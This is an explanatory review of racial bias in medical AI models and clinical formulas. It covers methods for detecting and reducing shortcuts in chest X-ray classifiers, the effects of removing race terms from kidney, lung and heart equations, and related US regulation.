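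Developers can also choose which images a model learns from. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, started with 15,000 Stanford X-rays and, in each of ten rounds, added the 2,000 whose predictions were least certain. They kept the network's features and replaced only its final layer with a set of decision trees, so they trained about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. This combination reduced the gaps between groups more than any other method they tried, both at Stanford and in Boston.

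Mottez and colleagues' measure of bias, however, depends partly on how common a condition is in each group. They used the difference between groups in the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of positive results that are correct at each detection rate. A model that guesses at random scores roughly the prevalence. In their Stanford data, 18.3% of Black patients' X-rays and 11.5% of White patients' had the label for an enlarged heart, so random guessing would produce a gap of about 7 points. For women with pleural effusion, they also report the share of missed cases. The largest difference between racial groups fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, but the models still missed 14–16% of cases, although the thresholds were set to detect more than 95%. The thresholds probably did not work as well for these patients as for those used to set them.

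### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

A developer who balances the data by race may overlook a stronger shortcut, such as which camera took the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that searches for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2026.

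G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It uses mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y once the attribute A is known:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example with prevalences of 30% and 10%, the entropy of the diagnosis is 0.722 bits, or 0.675 bits for someone who knows the patient's group. The mutual information is the difference, 0.047 bits, which gives a utility of about 0.05 on a scale where 1 means that the attribute fully determines the label. A utility that looks negligible can therefore correspond to a threefold difference in prevalence.

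The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers train the network on part of the data, predict the attribute for the rest, and repeat until every image has a prediction. If the disease changes the image, they train separate networks on sick and healthy patients, because a single network could guess the attribute by recognising the disease.

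Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have recovered the original height and width from other traces. According to ICT&health, a likely reason is that the images came from two clinics that used different cameras, one for high-risk patients and one for general skin care. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave almost no information about the label, so a network would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A network could still be more accurate on some skin colours than on others.

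To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and linked it to malignancy about as strongly as the real attributes were. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and few hospitals would have data in which an association is completely reversed.

The tool can also show where race enters indirectly. In medical notes checked for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that recognised paediatric notes would also pick out a mostly Black group.

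G-AUDIT can test only attributes recorded in the dataset. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer model that produced 40% more false positives when doctors had drawn on the skin. An audit would miss that shortcut unless the dataset included a label for the markings. A high score also doesn't show that an attribute is harmful, since a real cause of the disease can have high utility and detectability. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave that judgement to medical experts.

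### Distorting or cropping the image

Augmentation means training a network on altered copies of images so that it relies less on details the alterations disturb. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90° in either direction, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and added a fisheye effect. These alterations require no information about patients' race. The team used 194,359 Boston X-rays from Asian, Black and White patients.

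| Measure | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying Asian patients | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| AUROC for identifying Black patients | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| AUROC for identifying White patients | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Average AUROC for ten X-ray findings | 0.744 | 0.724 |

Distorting the images made race much harder to predict but diagnosis only slightly less accurate. Part of the drop in race prediction may have occurred because distorted test images are harder to read. But diagnostic networks trained on distorted images also contained less information about race when tested with a probe.

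Augmentation barely changed the racial gap in error rates. Wang and colleagues report a relative reduction of 5.45%, which is a fall from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points. The confidence intervals, 1.0 to 10.0 and 0.7 to 9.7, overlap almost completely. Either the diagnostic network had relied little on the information that augmentation removed, or the remaining information was enough to preserve the gap.

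Cropping removes parts of the image that the diagnosis should not need. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on Boston X-rays prepared in four ways, then tested them in Boston and at Stanford. The four included cropping, which kept a rectangle around the lungs; masking, which blacked out everything beyond a margin around them; and CLAHE, which evened out the contrast in small areas of the image. The table gives the AUROC for race, measured with a probe, and for diagnosis.

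| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Boston | Diagnosis, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

At Stanford, cropping reduced the AUROC for race by 0.030 and the AUROC for diagnosis by only 0.004. Masking reduced race prediction further, but it also reduced diagnostic performance much more than cropping did. In Boston, neither method changed race prediction much.

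The researchers interpret the probe's lower score at Stanford as a sign that the features encode less information about race. However, the probe was trained on X-rays from Boston and only tested on those from Stanford. The lower score shows that the clues it learned in Boston worked less well at Stanford, but a new probe trained on Stanford patients might still recover race from the same features. Cropping may have removed clues that work at both hospitals, such as the shape of the shoulders, and left others that work mainly in Boston.

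With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston. These networks already used ordinary augmentation and only frontal X-rays, so there may have been less for cropping to improve.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training acts on the network's internal features. The network has a shared part that turns an image into features, a disease classifier and a race classifier. The race classifier learns to predict race as well as it can, while the shared part learns features that help the disease classifier and hinder the race classifier. It does so by minimising:

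disease loss − λ × race loss

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight given to hiding race. One training step works as follows.

1. The network turns a batch of X-rays into features, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. The computer calculates the two losses by comparing the predictions with the recorded diagnosis and race.
3. It adjusts each classifier slightly to reduce that classifier's own loss.
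4. It adjusts the shared part slightly to reduce the disease loss and increase the race loss.

Suppose the network gives a sick patient a 70% chance of disease and gives the patient's recorded race a probability of 90%. With the usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the disease loss is 0.36 and the race loss is 0.11. A change in the features that lowered these probabilities to 60% and 50% would raise the losses to 0.51 and 0.69. Training minimises the disease loss minus λ times the race loss. If λ is 1, the change lowers this objective from 0.25 to −0.18, so training moves the features towards it even though the diagnosis gets worse. If λ is 0.1, the change raises the objective from 0.35 to 0.44, so training moves the features away from it. At a λ of about 0.26, the change leaves the objective the same. A real training step changes the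 probabilities much less, but the trade-off is the same.

A race classifier can fail during training because it is too simple or learns too slowly, even when the features still contain information about race. Developers should therefore train a new probe on the finished features. Relying on one test is generally risky. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 methods for finding shortcuts in a network's features. Three raised false alarms on artificial data that contained no shortcut, but requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these. That rule would also miss the weakest shortcuts, which only five methods detected.

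Developers have also applied adversarial training to models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. These models use contrastive training, which gives an X-ray and its own report similar features and mismatched pairs different ones. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) adds a classifier that predicts race from the image and report features together, and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate. The paper's motivating example is that enlarged hearts are more common in Asian patients than in Black or White patients in the Stanford collection. But Mottez and colleagues found the highest rate in Black patients (18.3%, compared with 12.9% in Asian patients), so the race that a model could learn to associate with enlarged hearts may depend on which X-rays researchers select.

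### Why full independence costs accuracy

If the features contain no information about race, a diagnosis based on them cannot contain any either. This is a problem when the disease really is more common in one group. Suppose the prevalence is 30% in group A and 10% in group B, and the groups are the same size. Then 75% of the people with the disease are in group A, and a perfect diagnosis would predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.60.

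Suppose a disease affects 300 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B. A model whose diagnoses are independent of group must give the same share of positive results in both. If that share is 20%, the model misses at least 100 sick people in A and wrongly diagnoses at least 100 healthy people in B. Any other share between 10% and 30% also leads to at least 200 errors, and shares outside that range lead to more. Even with perfect images and unlimited training data, the model would be wrong for at least 10% of the 2,000 people.

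*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that removing race from the features by adversarial training can improve accuracy only if the link between race and the label changes or disappears where doctors use the model. Removing race matters only if an ordinary network would have used it, which happens when race helps to predict the label in the training data. If the test patients come from the same source, race helps to predict their labels too, so removing it loses useful information.

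The proof assumes an ideal network that ignores anything irrelevant to the label. Real networks keep some of this information. Glocker and colleagues, for example, could recover some information about race even from random features. Removing irrelevant information might therefore help when data are limited. But when Jones and colleagues tested adversarial training on 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, it never clearly improved accuracy for test patients from the same source as the training patients.

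They then created a bias in one group's training data and tested the networks on unaltered data. The bias took one of three forms:

- a difference in presentation, which they created by altering the group's images;
- a difference in prevalence, which they created by removing some of the group's images;
- a difference in labelling, which they created by changing some of the group's diagnoses.

Adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the images differed between groups and the group was easy to recognise. It gave little benefit when the bias came from differences in prevalence or labelling. When the group was hard to recognise, the training made diagnosis less accurate for everyone, probably because the features that revealed the group were also useful for finding disease. Race is easy to recognise from chest X-rays, which favours the method, but that does not help if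 the bias comes from prevalence or labelling. The study also treated the original data as unbiased, although labels in the public X-ray collections are known to contain errors.

### Independence within each disease state

A less drastic method makes the features independent of race among sick patients and, separately, among healthy patients. The race classifier receives the diagnosis along with the features, so the features don't help it predict race merely by revealing who is sick, even when one group is sick more often. The network has to remove only the racial information that remains among people with the same diagnosis.

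A perfect diagnosis meets this condition, because every sick person gets one result and every healthy person the other, whatever their race. The difference in prevalence therefore no longer forces the model to make errors. If the method succeeds, every group has the same detection rate and the same false positive rate at any shared threshold.

This kind of training can still remove useful information. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, signs of severity reveal race among the sick, and training pushes the network to hide those signs. Wrong labels cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, 100 of the 700 people labelled "no finding" in one group were actually sick. Signs of disease would then reveal the group among supposedly healthy patients, so training would weaken the signs that the radiologists had missed.

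### Testing a model with counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray might have looked if one thing about the patient had been different. Ma and colleagues use such images to test whether a trained diagnostic model responds to race. Their system compresses an X-ray into a short numerical code and shifts the code to remove information about race. An image generator then rebuilds the X-ray with a different race specified. If the diagnostic model's predictions for the original and altered images differ by more than chance would explain, they consider the model biased.

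In experiments on artificial data, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. On chest X-rays, it flagged about 96% of strongly biased models at both Stanford and Boston, and about 15% of the least biased ones. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 models were strongly biased and the other 80 were among the least biased, the test would flag about 19 of the 20 and 12 of the 80, so nearly four in ten alarms would be false.

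The test assumes that race is independent of everything else in the image, including anatomy and signs of disease. This is not true when the prevalence of disease differs between groups. Removing all information about race from the code would then remove some information about disease, as in adversarial training. The generator might add or erase signs of disease when it changes the race, and a model that correctly responded to those signs would look biased.

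It is also unclear what the generator should change. Changing a patient's recorded race would not alter their chest, so the generator can change only features that are correlated with race in its training data. These might include body fat or traces of a portable machine. If the predictions differ, the model could therefore be responding to the machine.

Narrower changes are easier to interpret. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapted existing image generators to make highly localised changes to chest X-rays. They report that these images can help detect and reduce shortcut learning in a diagnostic classifier. For example, if altering only a drug port in the image changes the classifier's diagnosis of pneumonia, the port is clearly the cause, and a developer could train the classifier on both versions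 with the same label.

### Recalibration and group-specific thresholds

A hospital can also leave the network alone and adjust its output. Recalibration changes the scores so that they match how often patients actually have the disease. The network trained on reweighted data gave patients in both groups a 50% risk, or odds of 1, at an assumed prevalence of 20%. To correct this for a group, the hospital multiplies the odds by:

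odds of disease in the group / odds of disease in the weighted training data

For group A, this is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or 1.71, which gives a risk of 63%. For group B, it is 0.44, which gives 31%. The adjustment uses race openly, so the hospital can inspect or remove it, whereas a racial shortcut inside a network is hidden. The adjustment does not change how patients rank within a group, so it cannot help a network that is bad at telling sick people from healthy ones.

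Group-specific thresholds aim to equalise error rates across groups. Recalibration generally does not do this when prevalence differs between groups, so a hospital has to decide whether equal calibration or equal error rates matter more for the decision at hand.

Both methods need the patient's race when the doctor uses the model. The record may be blank or contain a staff member's guess, and a patient with one Black and one White parent may fit neither set of numbers. Critics can also object that two patients with identical X-rays may receive different care because their recorded race differs. If the hospital treats everyone with a risk above 50%, it would treat the patient in A but not the patient in B. The counterargument is that a risk of 50% is inaccurate for both patients. A threshold based on the X-ray view avoids the objection but corrects only the differences that come from the view.

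Detection rates measured in small groups are uncertain. If a hospital has only 50 sick patients in a group and the model detects 40 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A threshold meant to close a gap between groups could easily create one if it is based on so few people.

### Choosing a method for one chest X-ray model

Suppose a hospital's model for pleural effusion makes different errors in Black and White patients. The choice of method depends on the cause.

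| Assumed cause | Method it supports | Check that could show the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion is less common in Black patients only because of how this hospital receives referrals | Reweighting, or adversarial training within each disease state | Compare prevalence at a hospital with different referrals |
| Effusion is less common in Black patients wherever doctors will use the model | Recalibration, without forcing full independence from race | Compare CT results at several hospitals |
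| Staff use portable machines more often for one group | A threshold for each view, or cropping if the clues are near the edges | Compare standing and portable X-rays of the same patients |
| Racial features of the image distort the scores but say nothing about effusion | Adversarial training or augmentation | Test whether errors change at a new hospital when a probe recovers less about race |
| Radiologists miss more effusions in Black patients | New labels | Give a random sample CT scans, whatever their X-rays show |

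Checking the labels should come first, because every other comparison depends on them. Mottez and colleagues tried to do this by measuring how often eight radiologists disagreed with the majority view. The rates were 9.6% for White patients and 8.7% for Asian patients, so they concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of bias. But they gave no figure for Black patients, and radiologists can agree because they all missed the same effusion.

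Suppose the hospital's records show effusion in 300 of 1,000 White patients and 150 of 1,000 Black patients. The team gives CT scans to 200 randomly chosen patients from each group. If the scans show about 60 effusions in the White sample and 30 in the Black sample, the difference is real at that hospital, and data from other hospitals can show whether it exists elsewhere. If the scans show about 60 in each sample, radiologists have missed about half of the Black patients' effusions. Using only CT scans that doctors had already ordered would be cheaper, but the patients scanned would not be a random sample.

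If the team skipped this check and radiologists had missed half of the effusions in Black patients, a correction could do serious harm. Suppose the model works equally well in both groups, detecting 80% of effusions with a false positive rate of 10%. Among the 850 Black patients recorded as having no effusion, it would flag 70 of the 700 healthy people and 120 of the 150 whose effusions radiologists had missed. The team would calculate a false positive rate of 22% for Black patients and 10% for White patients. It might then raise the threshold for Black patients until the two rates matched. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads and the missed effusions look like the recorded ones, the model would detect only about 49% of effusions in Black patients after this change.

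## Clinical formulas that adjust for race, and the effects of removing it

Some clinical formulas have an explicit race term, so anyone can remove it, recalculate the result and see whose diagnosis or treatment changes. American doctors have done this on a national scale for kidney and lung function. It is harder to trace how a neural network uses race, because many internal features each carry a little of the information.

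### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. GFR figures in this section are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow and costly, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Creatinine can also rise for other reasons, such as a high-protein diet or the antibiotic trimethoprim, which raises it without changing filtration (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*).

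In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a formula that many American laboratories adopted. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the estimated GFR (eGFR) is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.38 gets an eGFR of 55. If his record lists him as Black, the formula multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 64. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so two men with identical blood tests could receive different diagnoses.

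The multiplier was based on data in which measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. The developers linked this difference to muscle mass. Mohottige and colleagues trace that claim to older body-measurement studies that used convenience samples and had no validated way of assessing muscle.

The racial categories were also flawed. In the study behind an earlier formula, from 1999, staff assigned each patient's ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysts counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 "others" as White. CKD-EPI reused those data in 2009. Most of its Black participants came from a single study of people with high blood pressure. That study included no one with diabetes, and nearly half of its participants had an annual income below $15,000.

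The multiplier also worked badly outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies of African patients, and of people with African ancestry living in Europe, in which the multiplier greatly overestimated kidney function. The 15.9% adjustment therefore seems to fit the Americans in the original studies, but not Black people everywhere.

### Two ways to take race out

The simplest way to remove race is to drop the multiplier and give everyone the result that non-Black patients used to get. The alternative is to refit the formula without race, as CKD-EPI did in 2021. CKD-EPI compared its formulas with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows each formula's median error for Black and non-Black participants. Some of the formulas also use a second blood marker, cystatin C.

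| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |
| 2012, cystatin C only | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

Refitting the creatinine formula did not narrow the difference between the groups, which is 7.6 points in both the second and third rows. The new formula splits the error between the two groups in proportions that depend on the share of Black people in the data. When the researchers varied that share, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups did not. Without race or another marker, the formula cannot distinguish two groups whose creatinine differs at the same GFR.

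The 2021 formula gives the man with a creatinine of 1.38 an eGFR of 59, whatever his race. If he is Black, he now has a diagnosis he would not have had before.

Many people are close to such a threshold. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, dropping the multiplier would put about 981,000 more Black adults below an eGFR of 60, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. CKD-EPI's projections for the 2021 formula show a smaller rise among Black adults, about 640,000. They also show about 3.4 million non-Black adults moving above 60, a larger change that gets much less attention. Some of these adults do have reduced kidney function.

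A lower eGFR can help a patient get earlier treatment, a referral to a specialist and a place on a transplant list, but it can also harm them by ruling out a drug or leading to too low a dose. For example, doctors stop the diabetes drug metformin below an eGFR of 30. If a laboratory using the 2009 formula simply dropped the multiplier, a Black patient's eGFR of 33 would fall to 28, and the patient would have to stop taking metformin.

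For patients with advanced kidney disease, the case for dropping the multiplier is stronger than the table suggests. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* covers Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the 2009 formula gave 34.9 with the race term and 30.1 without it, so the estimate without race was closer to the measured average. The paper also reports that this estimate correlated better with measured GFR (0.75 compared with 0.61), but removing the race term cannot explain the difference, because multiplying every patient's result by the same number does not change a correlation.

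### Cystatin C

Cells throughout the body release the protein cystatin C at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys filter it out. Its level depends much less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does, so there is less reason for a formula based on it to include race as a stand-in for either. In CKD-EPI's data, the difference in error between the groups was only 0.8 points with cystatin C alone.

A formula with a small average error can still be inaccurate for individuals. With cystatin C alone, 85% of Black participants had an estimate within 30% of their measured GFR, about the same as with the 2009 creatinine formula. With both markers and no race term, the figure was 91% in both groups. Obesity, inflammation and steroid drugs can raise cystatin C, but mostly different factors affect creatinine, so the errors partly cancel when the markers are combined. AJMC reported that the combined formula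 was more accurate than a new formula with either marker alone.

The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* offers weaker support for this. Formulas with both markers overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 points in both Black and non-Black participants. The confidence interval for Black participants ranged from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6, so the studies do not establish that the errors are equal.

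Countries use different formulas. The international kidney guideline KDIGO stated in 2024 that race "should not be included as a covariate" and recommended the best validated formula for each region, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). The review *CYSTATIN C* explains that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 formula without its race term, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe. A Black man with a creatinine of 1.38 could therefore have an eGFR of 55 in Europe, 59 in an American hospital that uses the 2021 formula, and 64 in an American hospital that has not switched. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes American adoption of the 2021 formula as uneven, so some hospitals may still not have switched.

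### Transplant waiting times

In the United States, an adult can usually start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis. With the race term, a Black patient reached 20 only when the unadjusted estimate had fallen to 17.3. If that estimate was falling by 2 points a year, the patient started building up waiting time about 16 months later than a non-Black patient with the same blood tests.

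The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned formulas with a race term in July 2022. The ban did not change the starting dates of people already on the list, some of which were too late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) introduced a correction, in force since 5 January 2023. A hospital must document that a Black patient's eGFR was once above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test, according to the national transplant registry, SRTR.

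According to HealthDay's report on a March 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, 21,119 patients had received a correction by June 2025. They gained a total of 51,061 years. The median gain was 1.7 years and the average was 2.4, so some patients must have gained far more than the median. One woman told Good Morning America that her starting date had moved from 2019 to 2015.

The policy was followed by about five additional transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings, according to the American Kidney Fund. That increase is modest given the large gains in waiting time, but waiting time is only one factor in who gets a kidney, along with blood group, immune compatibility and distance from the donor. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may have contributed. Because the correction reordered the list without adding kidneys, some other patients probably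 waited longer.

Hospitals in Philadelphia together stopped adjusting for race in several clinical formulas. More than 720 of their patients moved up the transplant list, and 63 of these had received a kidney by October 2024, according to Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024). Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that the changes also covered lung tests, guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, and a calculator that predicts whether a woman can safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean.

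### Lung function

Doctors compare a patient's lung test result with the results expected in healthy people of the same age, sex and height. In 2012, an international group called the Global Lung Function Initiative published race-specific equations, which also compare patients with people of their own race. Its newer race-neutral equations use the same standard for all races.

Suppose the lowest normal lung volume for men of a certain age and height is 3.4 litres for Black men and 4.1 litres for White men under race-specific equations, and 3.7 litres for both under race-neutral ones. Switching to the race-neutral equations would reclassify a Black man with 3.5 litres from normal to impaired, and a White man with 3.9 litres from impaired to normal.

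In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) used data from 369,077 people in health surveys, long-term studies and the transplant system to estimate how many Americans would be reclassified in this way.

| Classification | Americans who could change category |
|---|---|
| Lung impairment of any kind | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.2 million |
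| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.3 million |
| Severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.1 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Removing race from lung function formulas would increase diagnoses of impairment without airway obstruction, which usually means small lungs, by 141% among Black people and reduce them by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

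A diagnosis of impairment can also harm people. A Black applicant for a firefighting job might fail a lung test that they would have passed with the old equation, and a surgeon may decide that a patient with poor lung function cannot safely lose part of a lung. Bonner, Lagisetty and colleagues (2023) gave surgeons the same hypothetical Black patient with lung cancer, but varied the equation used to calculate the test results. With race-specific results, 79% of the surgeons recommended removing a whole lobe of the lung, the standard operation. With results based on a multiracial standard, only 53% did. If surgeons apply their old cut-offs to results from the new equations, some Black patients could miss out on an operation that might cure them.

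Diao and colleagues also found that race-specific and race-neutral equations predict symptoms, hospital visits, new lung disease and death about equally well. If smaller lungs were harmless in Black people, the race-specific equations should have predicted these outcomes better, because they treat a Black and a White patient as equally healthy when each is average for their own group. The result is therefore some evidence against race-specific norms, but it is weak because poverty and poor access to care can raise the death rate of Black patients for reasons unrelated to their lungs.

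### Heart risk

The 2013 American equations for the risk of heart attack and stroke had separate versions for Black and White adults. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published ten years later, omit race and add kidney function and an optional measure of neighbourhood deprivation. They put about half of American adults in a lower risk category than the 2013 equations did, but the developers also used newer and much larger datasets, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of removing race. PREVENT uses eGFR as its measure of kidney function, so any remaining racial difference in the eGFR formula's errors carries over into the heart estimate.

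### Arguments for and against race terms

Critics argue that adjusting for race can make the effects of disadvantage look biologically normal. If polluted air and poor nutrition have made a group's lungs smaller, a race-specific equation counts the damage as normal, and people who have it receive no diagnosis, treatment or compensation. The kidney formula similarly made kidney function look better in Black Americans, whose rate of kidney failure is two to four times that of White Americans. The California Health Care Foundation says such tools persist because doctors, software companies, medical societies and insurers share responsibility for them, and nobody is clearly in charge of replacing them.

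Defenders of race adjustment reply that removing race can make predictions worse for the patients the change is supposed to help. In *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, a doctor describes the duty to a patient as "predictive accuracy" and says that racial justice plays no part in that calculation. This position is coherent only where accuracy can be checked independently. Kidney formulas can be checked against measured GFR, and cancer models against later diagnoses. But lung equations define what is normal, and no measurement of a patient's lungs can show whether that definition is right.

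Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) offer a more specific defence in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. They studied which of 77,836 adults in the American South later developed colorectal cancer. A family history of the disease predicted it less well in Black participants than in White participants, and the researchers suggest that this is because Black patients' family histories are less reliably recorded. For example, a relative who never had access to a specialist may have died of an undiagnosed cancer.

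Suppose a fifth of Black patients and a fifth of White patients have a close relative with colorectal cancer, which raises their own risk from 1% to 3%. White patients' family histories are complete, but Black patients' histories omit half of the affected relatives. Among patients with no recorded family history, the risk is 1% for White patients and 1.2% for Black patients, because one in nine of these Black patients has an affected relative who wasn't recorded. A model without race would give both groups the same estimate, about 1.1% if the groups were the same size, which is too low for the Black patients and too high for the White patients.

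In the real data, the model without race also underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions and increased the share of Black people in the high-risk group, who might then be offered screening. The race term here partly corrects a fault in the records and does not represent anything in the body. It should therefore become unnecessary if the records improve, and it might do harm at a hospital where the records have already improved. Poor data are probably not the only reason for the underestimate. Less screening among Black patients, for example, would leave more growths in place to become cancers.

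### Replacing race with genetic ancestry

Some researchers would replace race with genetic ancestry, or use both. In 2021 two groups, led by Borrell and by Oni-Orisan, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* against ignoring race and ancestry in medicine. Oni-Orisan and colleagues, writing as Black geneticists, stressed that self-identified race correlates strongly with the continent people's ancestors came from. Witonsky and colleagues then proposed lung equations for African American and Puerto Rican children that use each child's estimated ancestry. They argue that ancestry varies widely within such groups, so a single adjustment for everyone in a group must be wrong for many children.

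Cerdeña and colleagues reject all three proposals. They point out that the study behind the claimed correlation first combined 23 racial and ethnic categories into seven and used genetic variants chosen with those categories in mind, which would have inflated the match. Even so, African ancestry ranged from 10.6% to 100% among people in the study's "African descent" category.

They also object that a continent is too large a unit. The sickle cell variant is common in Nigeria, Cameroon and Angola but rare in Morocco and Algeria, so "African ancestry" poorly predicts who has it. They would test directly for variants known to cause disease, as doctors can for APOL1 and Duffy-null, and measure the effects of racism separately.

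That works when researchers know which variants matter, but for lung function they mostly don't. Cerdeña and colleagues' concern about polluted air would apply even to a perfect estimate of ancestry, because adjusting for it would hide lung damage just as adjusting for race does, and more consistently. The same concern counts against the argument that an imprecise adjustment for ancestry is better than none until researchers identify the variants.

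Ancestry estimates also vary between testing companies. Prettyman and colleagues compared two commercial companies' reports for the same 451 people and found that they agreed on only 58% of a person's ancestry on average. For the nine people of African ancestry, agreement averaged 76%. Ortega and colleagues reported a slope of 11.8 ml of lung volume per percentage point of African ancestry. If the remaining 24 points all concerned African ancestry, a patient's expected lung volume from an equation with that slope could differ by about 280 ml depending on which company the hospital used.

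### Current practice and US law

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the health policy organisation KFF. Medical societies, laboratories and hospitals made most of these changes. The kidney transplant rules are an exception because they bind every American transplant centre.

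The main federal rule on the subject is a 2024 regulation from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, to "patient care decision support tools". These include flowcharts, formulas and calculators as well as AI software, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. HHS told them in a letter that they must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

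The regulation does not ban race terms, and HHS declined to prescribe a specific remedy. HHS judges complaints case by case and may consider a provider's size and resources, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The provider that uses a tool is responsible for it. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that HHS rejected requests to make developers share the liability. A small clinic is therefore responsible for a model that it did not build and may be unable to test.

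The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the rule on decision tools.

In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Until then, the department's Title VI regulations had also covered practices that unintentionally disadvantaged one racial group. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of care for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal the Section 1557 rule. But after the change,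 HHS seems unlikely to pursue a hospital merely because a model makes more errors in one racial group.

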